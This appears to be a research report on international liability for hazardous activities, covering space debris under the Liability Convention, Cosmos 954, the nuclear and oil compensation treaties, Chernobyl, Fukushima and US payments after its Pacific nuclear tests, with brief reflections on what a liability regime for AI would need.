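States have accepted liability without fault for one hazardous activity, launching objects into space. If a satellite or rocket falls on another country, the state responsible for the launch must compensate for the damage even if it took every precaution and broke no rule. This duty comes from the United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), usually called the Liability Convention, which took effect in September 1972.

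### Who must pay, and for what

Liability falls on the launching state, which is any state that launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or the facility for it. Suppose that Brazil pays India to launch a satellite from a base that Italy owns in Kenya. All four are launching states. If part of the rocket lands on a town in Peru and does $100 million of damage, Peru can claim the whole sum from any one of them, a rule known as joint and several liability. If Italy pays, it can seek contributions from the other three, but Peru does not have to wait for them to agree on their shares.

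A launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. Its only defence is to show that the claimant state, or the people that state represents, caused the damage wholly or partly, either intentionally or through gross negligence. This defence is not available if the launching state's activity violated international law.

For damage to another state's spacecraft in orbit, however, the launching state pays only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault. Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, connects liability without fault with "innocent victims", people who take no part in spaceflight. Satellite operators have chosen to be in orbit. But the fault rule has proved hard to use. Pedrazzi points to the lack of clear standards of diligence in space, and *New Avenues of Space Sustainability* (2026) calls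 fault liability there "nearly inoperative" because tracking is too poor to prove which object and operator caused a collision. Two communications satellites, one of them defunct, collided above Siberia in 2009, and no state is known to have made a claim.

If space objects launched by two states collide and debris falls on a third country, each launching state is absolutely liable to that country for the full damage. The two states then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish who was at fault.

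The convention does not protect a launching state's own nationals, who must rely on national law. It also excludes foreigners who take part in the operation or come to watch at the launching state's invitation. Everyone else is entitled to full compensation, enough to put them in the position they would have been in without the accident. The convention sets no cap, unlike the treaties that limit what the operator of a nuclear plant or an oil tanker owes.

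### How a government claims

Only governments can bring claims under the convention. The victims' own state has the first right to claim, then the state where the damage happened, then the state where the victims permanently live. The claiming state must act within a year of the damage, or of learning which state is liable. Victims do not have to exhaust local remedies first. They may sue in the launching state's courts instead, but their government cannot claim for the same damage under the convention while that case is pending.

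If a year of negotiation produces no settlement, either government can demand a Claims Commission, with one member from each side and a chair they choose together. A government cannot block the commission by refusing to appoint its member, because the chair can then decide alone. The commission's decision binds the two governments only if they have agreed that it will. Otherwise, it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith but need not follow. Pedrazzi regards this procedure as the convention's main flaw.

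A 1971 United Nations report records Canada's proposal to let states declare in advance that they would accept such decisions as binding. Austria has since made that declaration towards any state that does the same, according to a UK Government list. When the General Assembly adopted the convention, Canada abstained along with Iran, Japan and Sweden.

### Why governments accepted it

Governments that would not accept strict liability for their chemical plants accepted absolute liability for spaceflight, probably in part because so few of them risked having to pay. Only a handful of states could reach orbit in the 1960s, and they mostly ran the launches themselves, so they were answering for their own conduct more than for a private industry's. Launches are also hard to hide, and investigators can examine wreckage, so a launching state could expect to pay only for damage that was demonstrably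 its own.

The people under the flight path had a strong case too. They could not inspect the rocket or get out of its way, and most had no say in the launch. They do get some benefit from spaceflight, since satellites help forecast the weather even for countries that have never launched one. According to Pedrazzi, the regime's only basis is an idea of fairness, that because spaceflight benefits humankind but is dangerous, the people it happens to harm should not have to bear the loss.

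Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, observe that two countries that expose each other to equal risks might as well each bear their own losses and save the cost of litigation. This argument had some force between the United States and the Soviet Union, but none for a country without rockets, which faced the risk of falling debris without imposing that risk on others.

The Soviet Union had wanted to ban private activity in space, while the United States wanted companies to be free to operate there. They compromised in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which allows companies to operate in space, but requires a state to authorise and continuously supervise them and makes it internationally responsible for what they do. According to Pedrazzi, the prevailing view is that a company's activities automatically count as the state's. This goes well beyond the duty to prevent harm, under which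 a state is responsible only for its own failure to regulate. Some lawyers have argued instead that a state can escape responsibility for a company's activities by proving that it supervised the company properly.

### Cosmos 954

Cosmos 954 was a Soviet naval satellite that tracked ships by radar. It had a nuclear reactor because large solar panels would have slowed it down in its low orbit. The reactor was supposed to move to a higher orbit when the mission ended, but the satellite went out of control weeks after its launch in September 1977 and the manoeuvre failed (Pietkiewicz, 2023, *The “Liability Convention” in a Clash with Practice*). On 24 January 1978 it broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris along a strip about 600 kilometres long.

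The Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) includes Canada's full statement of claim. Canada complained that the Soviet Union had given no warning and then answered urgent questions about the satellite's reactor late and incompletely. The Soviet ambassador had predicted only "insignificant local pollution", but all but two of the fragments that searchers recovered were radioactive, some lethally. The Soviet Union offered to send specialists, but Canada replied that it urgently needed answers to its questions.

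The search lasted until October 1978:

| Phase of the search | Cost to Canada | Part included in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January to 20 April 1978 | C$12.05 million | C$4.41 million |
| 21 April to 15 October 1978 | C$1.92 million | C$1.63 million |
| Total | C$13.97 million | C$6.04 million |

Canada claimed less than half of its costs because, according to Schwartz and Berlin, it excluded what it would have spent on the same personnel and equipment anyway. It also excluded the roughly $3 million that the United States spent helping.

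It was hard to say what the satellite had damaged, because it had hit no person or building and the Liability Convention defines damage as death, injury, impaired health, or loss of or damage to property. Canada argued that radioactive debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use, and that Canada had a duty to limit the consequences by searching and cleaning up. It relied on the convention's rule of absolute liability and on the Outer Space Treaty. It also argued from general international law that the satellite's intrusion violated Canadian sovereignty and that absolute liability for very risky activities had become a general principle binding on states.

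One contemporary critic, Peter Haanappel, thought that "damage", however broadly read, could not include the cost of preventing harm that never occurred. Schwartz and Berlin answered that the contamination was itself material damage, even if it was hard to price. Their argument is stronger, since land that nobody can safely enter has lost its value even if nobody has yet been hurt there. But they found the claim that a satellite's mere entry creates a right to compensation extremely weak.

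Negotiations began in 1980, about a year after Canada filed its claim. On 2 April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and a little over a fifth of what Canada had spent.

### Whether the convention has ever been applied

The Cosmos 954 settlement does not mention the Liability Convention, though lawyers often cite the case as the one time that states have applied it. In the official text from the Government of Canada, the Soviet Union pays C$3 million "in full and final settlement of all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite. The three articles contain no admission of liability and no legal ground for the payment. Pietkiewicz concludes that the settlement was not based on the convention, whose provisions he is inclined to call "dead".

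Canada cited the convention's rule of absolute liability by number and filed its claim one day before the first anniversary of the crash. Under the convention, governments must negotiate before they ask for a commission, so a claim will normally end in a negotiated payment. Parties often settle without saying who was right.

Still, the protocol does not show whether Moscow thought it owed the money or was paying to end an embarrassment, and on its face the payment looks much like an ex gratia one. One state has invoked the convention against another, but no commission has ever applied it. Cosmos 954 is therefore weak authority on what counts as damage. The General Assembly dealt with part of that uncertainty in 1992 by adopting principles on nuclear power in space. These provide that compensation under the convention includes properly documented costs of search, recovery and clean-up. They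 are not binding, though Pedrazzi considers them very important for interpreting the convention.

There is some other evidence that governments take the duty seriously. Before the American space station Skylab fell on Australia in 1979, NASA's general counsel said that the United States would certainly pay for any damage that a claimant could trace to the station. Skylab scattered tons of debris across the desert, but nobody reported any harm and Australia made no claim.

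### Falling debris since 2023

Far more space hardware falls to Earth now than a decade ago, and much of it belongs to companies. The US military issued about 820 re-entry alerts in 2025, up from 110 a decade earlier, according to *Giant Space Junk Falling from Overhead* (Asahi Shimbun Globe+, 2026), a Japanese translation of a *New York Times* article. Yet as of 2025, the only known claim by one state against another for damage by a space object was the one over Cosmos 954, according to Agaba of McGill University in *Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties*.

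The best-documented recent payment went to a family in Florida. In March 2024, a 1.6-pound piece of metal went through their roof and two floors while their son was in the next room. It came from a pallet of old batteries that the International Space Station had discarded three years before. Because the family were American, the convention did not cover their claim against the United States. In *A Defense Attorney's Guide to the Galaxy*, their lawyer, Worthy (2025), describes asking NASA to accept strict liability in line with the country's international commitments, and arguing negligence as an alternative. NASA settled after six months and paid the family and its insurer $44,151.22, so no court ruled on either argument.

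Eighty Texas residents are suing SpaceX over cracked foundations and burst pipes that they blame on its rocket launches (Popa, 2026, *80 Texas residents are suing SpaceX*). If the same launches cracked a house across the nearby border, Mexico could at least present a claim under the convention, although lawyers still debate whether it covers damage without a physical impact.

Foreign victims have the stronger rule on paper but depend on their governments to invoke it. In December 2024 a metal ring weighing about 500 kilograms, by the Kenya Space Agency's estimate, fell on the village of Mukuku. Officials needed months to trace it to a French rocket that had launched an American broadcasting satellite more than sixteen years earlier. As a party to the convention, Kenya would not have to prove that France was careless, but the Maxwell School's *O'Keefe Quoted in New York Times Article on Space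 Debris* (2026) describes villagers with cracked homes and no clear path to compensation. Uganda is in a weaker position because it had not joined the convention when debris, probably from SpaceX, damaged property there in 2023. Agaba warns that under general international law Uganda might have to prove fault.

Many losses are too small to interest a foreign ministry. In February 2025 a tank from a SpaceX rocket landed behind a warehouse in Poland and damaged some electrical equipment and a concrete block, according to Universe Today's *When Space Junk Comes Home*. After pieces of a SpaceX craft landed on a Canadian farm without apparent damage, a writer for Scientific American asked contacts at the Canadian Space Agency how to hold the company accountable, and they suggested e-mailing it.

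A state is not liable under the convention for danger alone. Two of SpaceX's Starship rockets exploded over busy airspace within three months. Vogell, Philip and Waldron (2026), in *We're Too Close to the Debris*, describe how a pilot carrying 283 passengers ran low on fuel while avoiding one explosion, declared an emergency and flew through a debris zone to reach an airport. If debris had struck a foreign airliner, the United States would have been absolutely liable. It owes nothing under the convention for the fright, and probably nothing for the extra fuel used to avoid the debris.

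The convention also lets each government decide whether to recover the money from the company. In the United States, Worthy explains, a launch company must insure itself for at most $500 million of damage to third parties, and the government covers roughly the next $3 billion. By contrast, Teige (2026) reports in *Satellite Damage Beyond Insurance* that Estonia's cabinet backed a bill in November 2026 that would let the state recover an entire international payment from a satellite operator that was not at fault.

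### What another technology would need

The model depends above all on victims being able to trace the damage to an object and the object to a state. Cosmos 954 was easy to trace because the Soviet Union had reported the launch to the United Nations and one fragment had Cyrillic lettering on it. Tracing the Kenyan ring took months, and in orbit the rule has gone almost unused because the evidence is poor. Tracing harm that spreads gradually through many countries, as harm from an AI system might, would require some substitute for physical debris.

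It also helps that bystanders are easy to tell apart from participants. The drafters gave absolute protection to people on the ground and weaker protection to those who had put their own property in orbit. If most of the people a technology injures also use it, the argument for treating them all as bystanders is weaker, though it still applies to those who never agreed to the risk.

A state must also be able to stop the activity. A rocket needs a launch site, and a government that can refuse permission to use one has a fair chance to avoid liability. It would be harder to justify holding a state liable for something that anyone could do at home without its knowledge.

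The lack of a cap on compensation is the feature of the convention that drafters of other treaties should be most cautious about copying. States have promised unlimited compensation for an activity whose largest international claim so far was C$6 million, and the launching state paid only half of that. If damage reached hundreds of billions of dollars, the launching state would have a strong reason to reject the claims commission's recommendation, and the convention would allow it to do so.

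## Liability of the operator, with the state as a backup

For almost every hazardous activity except spaceflight, governments have preferred to make the company pay first. Some of their treaties require the state to provide extra money if the company's is not enough, and others do not. Governments developed this model for nuclear power stations and oil tankers from the 1960s onwards. In 2006 the International Law Commission turned it into eight general principles, meant for industries without a treaty of their own.

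### Damage under the 2006 principles

The principles cover significant damage, which includes deaths and injuries, damage to property (including cultural heritage), harm to the environment, and the reasonable costs of restoration and emergency response. According to the International Law Commission, a loss may be significant in one region but not in another, and opinions about how much pollution is tolerable change over time.

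The definition also covers some business losses. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2005), which summarises a debate among governments, records support for compensating fishing and tourism firms if the link between the accident and their lost income is clear. A hotel could then claim for income lost because guests avoided an oily beach, even if it did not own the beach. The claims of the Northport merchants in the Trail Smelter case would probably still fail, because their losses came from their customers' poverty rather than from their own use of the land.

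Damage to nature counts even if nobody loses money. As a sign of where the law is going, the International Law Commission cites the United Nations body that handled claims from the 1991 Gulf War and approved $5.26 billion for environmental and public health damage. But those claims came from a war, not a lawful industry, so they are weak evidence of what a factory's neighbours could expect.

The principles do not cover damage to places that belong to no state, such as the high seas. They also apply only to harm caused by the "physical consequences" of an activity, so they do not require a government to compensate foreign exporters ruined by a tariff increase.

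### Who pays, and in what order

Under Principle 4, the state of origin should arrange compensation in four steps. In the earlier example of the chemical plant near the border, the damage is $500 million and the company can pay only $200 million, including insurance.

The state should first make the operator liable without proof of fault. The operator can be a parent company or a state agency, but not an employee. A state may also make someone else liable. The International Law Commission says the aim is to reach the party with the most effective control of the risk, or the one able to pay.

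The state should also require the operator to hold insurance, a bond or some other guarantee. National law may let victims claim directly from the insurer, which helps if the company has collapsed. But insurers have to estimate how often accidents will happen and how many people will claim, and a new industry such as frontier AI has little accident history on which to base those estimates.

"In appropriate cases", the state should also require a fund for the whole industry. If the country's chemical companies had paid into such a fund and it contributed $100 million, the shortfall in the example would fall from $300 million to $200 million.

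For the rest, the state of origin should ensure that "additional financial resources are made available". It could use its own budget, collect money from businesses that benefit from the activity, or tax the industry's customers. The Commission chose not to fix the state's share and did not require the state to set up a government fund, so if the government does nothing, the town is still $200 million short.

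States may also cap what an operator owes, as long as victims still receive prompt and adequate compensation. Supporters say caps keep useful industries in business, make the risk insurable, and give operators something in return for being liable even when they were careful. The Commission found none of these points self-evident. It warned that a very low cap could become a "licence to pollute" and advised states to set limits high enough to match the danger.

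### Equal access to courts

Under Principle 6, foreign victims should have remedies in the state of origin that are at least as prompt, adequate and effective as those of local people hurt in the same accident. For example, a court might have to stop demanding a deposit from foreign claimants to cover the other side's legal costs, or stop refusing them legal aid. The Nordic countries went further in a 1974 convention, which allows a Dane living downwind of a Swedish factory to challenge its permit in Sweden on the same terms as a Swede, as well as claim compensation afterwards.

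Equal treatment helps foreigners in countries whose courts turn them away. In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2873rd meeting* (2006), Giorgio Gaja, an Italian member, said that states generally offered no remedy for damage outside their own territory. But equal treatment lets foreigners claim only what a country gives its own citizens, which may be almost nothing after an industrial accident.

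### "Should" and "shall"

Nearly every sentence of Principle 4 uses "should". If the principle were part of a treaty under which states "shall" ensure compensation, a state that left the town $200 million short would be in breach and would owe reparation, so its duty to arrange payment would in effect become a duty to pay.

In May 2006 Michael Matheson, the American member of the International Law Commission, argued for keeping the word "should" in the principles. He said that states were not prepared to accept general liability for private activities. He thought they had agreed to such ambitious principles only because the principles were not obligations, and that their support would "decline dramatically" if the wording changed.

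Martti Koskenniemi of Finland accepted the forecast but disliked what it implied. He complained that the text had turned the rights of pollution victims into a search for the best economic solution, which was sometimes "for the loss to be borne where it fell". In negotiations without fixed rights, he said, the more powerful interests could usually dictate the terms. Matheson replied that the whole purpose of the text was to compensate victims, and that states were free only to choose the means. Both descriptions are fair, but the example of the town supports Koskenniemi, since a state can follow the rules and still choose means that do not produce the money.

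Other parts of the text use "shall". After an accident, the state of origin "shall promptly notify" the states that may be affected, and states "shall" give their courts power to hear claims. The word does not make these provisions binding, because the whole document is a recommendation. States are still bound by any duties they have under customary law, which probably include warning neighbours of an emergency.

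### How the Commission settled on the operator

The UN General Assembly first recommended a study of the subject in 1973, according to the background note in its *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities*. The International Law Commission's early work focused on the state. Even the Commission's 1996 draft, under which liability arose from the harm itself, only required the state of origin and the affected state to negotiate compensation, taking into account how careful the state of origin had been and how much the victims had already received elsewhere. The draft did not set an amount or guarantee a result.

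In 1997 the Commission split the subject in two and dealt with prevention first. When it returned to compensation in 2002, it described the task as the "allocation of loss". This let it spread the cost among companies, insurers, funds and perhaps the state without first deciding that the state was liable.

Governments disagreed about the first version when they discussed it in 2004. Some wanted a larger role for the state because the state, not the company, is the main subject of international law. According to UN General Assembly records, they argued that the state already had a prima facie obligation to compensate, because it must not knowingly let its territory be used against other states, and that it could then recover the money from the operator. Others answered that private companies ran most of these activities and that heavy state responsibility did not reflect existing law. Some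 thought it "very sweeping" to impose strict liability for all significant damage, when existing treaties did so only for certain industries and usually with a cap.

The UN General Assembly's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2007) also records doubts that states could make insurance available to every hazardous enterprise. It notes that industry funds were uncommon in developing countries and that an international fund might have to take their place. Some governments still wanted the state of origin to pay more, particularly if it had authorised the activity that caused the damage. Others preferred the weaker duty because the activities were lawful.

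The Commission asked the General Assembly to endorse the principles and urge states to carry them out, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2006). The Assembly's resolution, *Principles on the allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006), which it adopted on 4 December, only "takes note" of the text and commends it to the attention of governments.

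The UN General Assembly returned to the subject in 2007 and then every three years, without producing a treaty. Its resolution *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022) still refers to principles in an annex. Paula Escarameia, a Portuguese member of the Commission, had predicted in 2006 that the principles could become a convention, "if not immediately then in 20 years' time".

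### Nuclear power

The nuclear treaties are the oldest part of the model. Western European countries signed the Paris Convention in 1960, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 made similar rules available to the rest of the world. Both channel liability to the plant's operator. If a manufacturer supplied the defective pipe that caused a leak, the victims still claim from the operator. The operator can recover from the manufacturer only if their contract allows it or somebody at the manufacturer meant to cause the damage.

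Channelling spares victims from having to work out who was at fault. It also protects suppliers, who in the 1950s were unwilling to sell reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Insurers benefit too, because they can commit their whole capacity to one policy instead of spreading it across many. In exchange, the operator is liable even without fault and has few defences, chiefly war and insurrection. Claims normally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened.

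The original limits were very low, and governments have raised them. Revised versions of the Paris Convention and of the Brussels convention that supplements it took effect in January 2022. They provide three layers of money. Suppose that an accident at a French reactor does €10 billion of damage in France and Germany, which belong to both treaties:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Share of the damage |
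|---|---|---|---|
| First | The operator, through its insurance or other guarantee | €700 million | 7% |
| Second | The French state | €500 million | 5% |
| Third | All the member states together | €300 million | 3% |
| Unpaid | Victims, or governments that choose to help them | €8.5 billion | 85% |

If the court divided the money evenly, a German farmer who had lost €200,000 would receive €30,000. The farmer could not sue the operator for the rest, because French law caps the operator's liability at the €700 million minimum. Countries may set a higher cap or none.

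German taxpayers would also contribute to the third layer, although the reactor was French and Germany has closed its own reactors. Each member's contribution depends on both the size of its economy and its nuclear capacity. The operator and the state are also less separate than they appear in the table, because the French state wholly owns the operator, EDF, and must cover the first layer if EDF's insurance does not pay.

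Under the 1997 version of the Vienna Convention, the first layer must be at least 300 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or roughly $400 million. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, also from 1997 and in force since 2015, adds a fund to which member states contribute mostly in proportion to their nuclear capacity. It normally reserves half of that fund for victims outside the country of the accident. This is one of the few rules in the field that give foreigners an advantage, and it makes sense because local victims can press their own government for more.

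The United States shows that much higher limits are possible. After a serious accident, operators there must contribute up to about $158 million for each large power reactor they run. With the damaged plant's own insurance, the total comes to around $16 billion. That is about ten times the money available under the Paris and Brussels conventions, and nearly all of it comes from the industry.

Some countries have stayed outside the treaties because they cap liability. Austria has no working nuclear power station, but its neighbours have several. It never ratified the Paris Convention, and its 1999 law sets no limit on what a nuclear operator owes. An Austrian victim could win full compensation at home but might then have to persuade a foreign court to enforce the award.

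### Oil tankers

The oil treaties make the owner of the tanker liable, not the company that charters it. The owner is liable even without fault, up to a limit that rises with the size of the ship, and must carry insurance if the ship transports more than 2,000 tonnes of oil in bulk. When the damage exceeds the owner's limit, an international fund pays additional compensation. Companies that receive over 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea finance the fund, so a refinery in Japan helps pay for a spill in France.

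Since November 2003, the liability limit for the largest tankers has been about 90 million special drawing rights, and the owner and the fund together pay up to 203 million, or roughly $280 million. A supplementary fund, which fewer countries have joined, raises the total to 750 million, or about $1 billion.

Governments pay almost nothing under this system. The state where the tanker is registered owes victims no compensation, even if it failed to inspect the ship, unless they can make a separate case for state responsibility. This is a weakness, because shipowners can choose a country of registration for its low costs. But the system makes the entire industry, including the importers who benefit from cheap transport, pay for its accidents.

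Operator liability has also left large bills with the countries that suffered the damage. The tanker *Prestige*, registered in the Bahamas, broke up off Spain in 2002. The owner's insurance and the international oil spill compensation fund could together provide €171.5 million, but in 2018 Spain's Supreme Court put the damage at around €1.5 billion. By then the Bahamas had paid nothing, and Spain had paid many of the victims itself.

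After the *Erika* sank off Brittany in 1999, the French government and the oil company Total agreed to be compensated last. Because they held back their large claims, the fund had enough to pay the other victims' accepted claims in full. France acted as a backup, as a state should under Principle 4, but it was the victim and not the state of origin.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Soviet authorities announced the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Governments in several countries banned contaminated milk, vegetables and meat, and compensated their own farmers. Restrictions on some British sheep farms lasted until 2012.

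No state pressed a claim against the Soviet Union over the Chernobyl accident. The country belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention, so no treaty obliged it to pay, and it had not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Under customary law, a claimant state would have had to show that the Soviet Union lacked diligence. The flaws in the reactor's design and the late warning were promising evidence, but the Soviet Union held most of the records.

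The amount of the losses would also have been difficult to prove, because European governments had set different safety limits for food and the Soviet Union could have argued that some losses came from excessive caution. Governments probably had political motives too. They wanted Soviet cooperation on reactor safety, and many had nuclear power stations themselves and were reluctant to set a precedent. Western European states, which were at risk from accidents at Eastern European plants, later helped pay for safety improvements there.

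Under operator liability, the Soviet government would still have been liable for Chernobyl, because the state ran the plant. Under the 2006 principles a state can be the operator, and some governments said in the UN General Assembly debate that it would then be the first to pay. The losses also far exceeded the compensation available under any treaty. Belarus, which received much of the fallout, estimated its losses over thirty years at $235 billion. That figure includes lost economic opportunities that a court might not accept, but even 1 per cent of it would exceed the €1.5 billion now available under the Paris and Brussels conventions.

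When a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi power station in 2011, Japan belonged to none of the nuclear liability treaties. Japanese law made the operator, TEPCO, liable regardless of fault and without a cap, but required financial security of only ¥120 billion. In 2023 the government raised its estimate of the total cost to ¥23.4 trillion. Compensation accounted for ¥9.2 trillion of this (roughly $60 billion), more than seventy times the required security.

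Unlimited liability would have been worth little if TEPCO had gone bankrupt. The Japanese government set up a public body that gives the company money to pay victims, and TEPCO and the other nuclear operators pay it back over decades. Most of the victims' compensation depended on this state funding. The state also took a controlling stake in TEPCO. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held that the state did not owe victims damages for failing to make TEPCO strengthen the plant, because such measures would probably not have stopped a tsunami of that size.

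### Whether the state should owe the remainder

It makes sense for the operator to pay first because it maintains the equipment and knows its weak points, and an insurer can charge it more if it is careless. Victims also have a known defendant and do not need their government to take up the case. Under the Space Liability Convention, victims do need a government to claim for them, and Canada waited more than three years for a partial payment over Cosmos 954. Insurers and funds can often settle claims without a trial, though the *Prestige* litigation shows that claims can still be delayed when there is too little money to pay them.

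These reasons do not explain why the state should escape the part that the company cannot pay. Once the damage exceeds the cap, the operator owes the same for a €1 billion accident as for a €100 billion one, so liability gives it no further reason to guard against the larger one. The government that licenses the plant can still reduce that risk. If it owed the remainder, it would have a reason to demand more insurance or refuse a site next to a foreign city. A company might take less care if it expected the state to pay, but the state could charge it for the guarantee or recover the money afterwards.

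Matheson's point about consent is harder to answer, because a treaty that makes states liable for private industry helps nobody if states refuse to join it. But governments have been slow to accept even treaties that put liability on companies, so sparing the state has not been enough to win consent. Xue Hanqin, the Chinese member of the International Law Commission, told the Commission that many existing conventions on compensation had very few parties. A 1993 European convention on dangerous activities never took effect, and neither did a 1999 protocol on hazardous waste or a 2003 protocol on industrial accidents.

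The Brussels convention is better evidence of what governments will accept. Its members promised public money for nuclear victims whether or not a regulator was careless, but they fixed the amount in advance. They could extend that promise to other industries and set the amount much higher. So far they have refused to promise an unlimited amount, and without that promise victims bear most of the loss from the largest accidents.

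This matters more for foreigners than for local people. Japan had no cap on TEPCO's liability and no treaty that required it to rescue the company, but the victims of Fukushima were its own citizens, and no Japanese government could easily have left them unpaid. A government whose reactor had mainly injured people in another country would face much less pressure to ensure that the victims were paid.

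## Compensation without admitted liability after United States nuclear tests

An ex gratia payment, which a government makes without accepting a legal duty to pay, can settle a dispute without resolving whether that government broke the law. The United States made such payments after testing nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, in the central Pacific. The American government built the bombs, chose the site and carried out the detonations, so it could not argue that a private company did the damage, as a state that only licenses a chemical plant can.

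### The Lucky Dragon

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test called Bravo. Its yield of 15 megatons was the largest of any American test. Several hours later, radioactive ash fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23. Some of the men had burns by the time they reached Japan.

American officials settled on the form of the payment within weeks. In a telegram from Tokyo on 15 April, the American ambassador, Allison (1954), passed on a Japanese official's suggestion that the United States pay a lump sum for Japan to distribute. Allison saw that this would avoid setting a precedent for paying the fishing industry's indirect losses, which could mean "extensive and continuing liability in Japan and elsewhere". The State Department agreed that a single ex gratia payment suited it best.

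The embassy proposed $150,000 in compensation, while Japan put its losses at slightly over $7 million, according to *Compensation for Japanese Injured in Bikini Incident* (Drumright, 1954). About $800,000 of Japan's figure was for direct damage, and the rest was for lost profits, lower fish prices and government spending. At the end of June, President Eisenhower approved up to $1 million. *Special Compensatory Relief and Rehabilitation Assistance for Japan* (Stassen, 1954) had proposed taking the money from foreign aid funds. By July, Japanese ministers had conceded that $7 million was unreasonable, according to a telegram in U.S. Department of State files (1954).

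Then one of the crew, Kuboyama, died. In October, according to McClurkin's *Bikini Compensation*, Japan's foreign minister, Katsuo Okazaki, told American officials that a settlement of $1 million would now bring down the Japanese government. Okazaki suggested $2 million. The State Department's lawyers were willing to go that high, mainly to avoid a joint legal investigation into whether the United States was liable. According to McClurkin's *OCB Meeting on October 27* (1954), they feared that an inquiry "might set dangerous precedents".

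The two governments also negotiated the wording of the note. Allison (1954) reported on 17 December that Japan's Foreign Office believed the United States was legally liable but did not want to press the point. The Foreign Office asked the Americans to delete a phrase that called the payment an "act of grace" made without reference to legal liability. The embassy replied that this was the essential point of the note. Ten days later, according to Allison (1954), Japan accepted the substance but asked for the Latin term "ex gratia", because "act of grace" sounded in Japanese as if the United States were the superior party.

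The United States and Japan exchanged notes on 4 January 1955. McCool (1956) circulated the text to the American Atomic Energy Commission in *Compensation to the Japanese Government*. The United States offered $2 million "without reference to the question of legal liability". Japan accepted the money in full settlement of all claims from the 1954 tests and could divide it as it saw fit.

The Japanese cabinet earmarked 75 per cent of the compensation ($1.5 million) for the tuna industry. The port city and the hospitals that had treated the crew received $108,000, and the boat's owner and crew shared $151,000. The fishermen received about $5,500 each on average, together roughly 6 per cent of the total. Most of the money thus went towards the indirect losses for which American officials had refused to set a precedent. They could tolerate this because the notes contained no rule that another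 country's fishing industry could cite.

Japan did fairly well out of the arrangement, receiving two and a half times its own estimate of the direct damage within ten months and without having to prove anything in court. But Japan had unusual leverage, because the United States wanted it as an ally and wanted the incident forgotten. In December, Robertson (1954) advised in *Bikini Compensation* that the United States pay the full $2 million, because Japan's new minority government faced an election and was unlikely to accept less.

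### The settlement with the Marshall Islands

The Marshallese had much less leverage. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States carried out 67 known nuclear tests in their islands, with a combined force of about 7,200 Hiroshima bombs. From 1947 it governed the islands as a United Nations trust territory, and it had promised to protect the people's health, land and resources. The Marshallese did not yet have their own state, so the case is an imperfect model of cross-border harm, but the American duty to them was, if anything, stronger than a duty to people in a foreign state.

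The United States moved the 167 people of Bikini off their atoll in 1946. It declared the atoll habitable in 1968 and some of them went back, but they had to leave in 1978 because radioactive caesium was building up in their bodies. According to the UN human rights office (OHCHR) report *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment of* (2024), Marshallese petitioners asked the UN Trusteeship Council in May 1954 to stop the tests. The United States exploded another bomb the following week. The council then recommended precautions but let the tests continue.

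The people of Enewetak, the other test site, expected to be away for three to five years. They spent 33 years on a smaller atoll, at times close to starvation, according to their lawyer, Pevec (2006), in *The Marshall Islands Nuclear Claims Tribunal*. In the early 1980s they and other islanders brought fourteen lawsuits in the United States, seeking more than $5 billion in total. They could sue there because the American government had consented to certain claims in its own courts. They argued that it had taken their land without the "just compensation" that the US constitution requires, and had broken implied contracts. The court allowed the main claims to proceed.

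While the cases were pending, the two governments negotiated a settlement, the Section 177 agreement, which they signed in June 1983. It took effect in October 1986 together with the Compact of Free Association, the treaty under which the islands became self-governing. Rejecting the settlement would therefore probably have delayed self-government.

In the compact, the United States accepted "the responsibility for compensation owing" to Marshallese citizens for damage from the tests. This was more than it had conceded to Japan, so the term "ex gratia" fits only some of its payments to the islands. But it did not admit that the tests were unlawful, and no court set the amount.

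The United States paid $150 million into a fund. In return, the Marshall Islands released the United States from all claims, "past, present and future", and American courts lost jurisdiction over them. The Marshall Islands also promised to cover the United States against further claims, up to the same amount.

The fund was meant to earn $18 million a year, a return of 12 per cent, which would produce $270 million over fifteen years without spending the capital. The people of the four worst-affected atolls (Bikini, Enewetak, Rongelap and Utrik) would receive $183.75 million of this. A new Nuclear Claims Tribunal would have $45.75 million to pay awards, and the rest would go to health care, monitoring and the tribunal's running costs.

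The fund earned only about $160 million by 2001, according to tribunal figures in the Congressional Research Service's 2005 report for Congress, *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress*. By paying a lump sum instead of promising $18 million a year, the United States passed the risk of poor investments to the islanders.

### What the tribunal awarded

The tribunal could decide what each claimant should receive, but it had no power over the United States. In 1991, the tribunal began compensating people for illnesses. Claimants had to show only that they had lived in the Marshall Islands during the tests and had a disease on the tribunal's list, which grew from 25 conditions to 35 by 2005. The tribunal then presumed that radiation had caused the disease.

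The tribunal presumed causation because nobody could tell which cancers the tests had caused. In 2004 the US National Cancer Institute estimated that the roughly 14,000 people exposed would develop about 6,130 cancers over their lifetimes, of which fallout would cause about 530. To be sure of compensating those 530 people, the tribunal had to be ready to pay more than eleven times as many. The State Department complained that the tribunal was too generous, partly because it paid for conditions that American programmes did not recognise. But Congress already used a similar presumption for its own citizens who had lived downwind of the Nevada test site.

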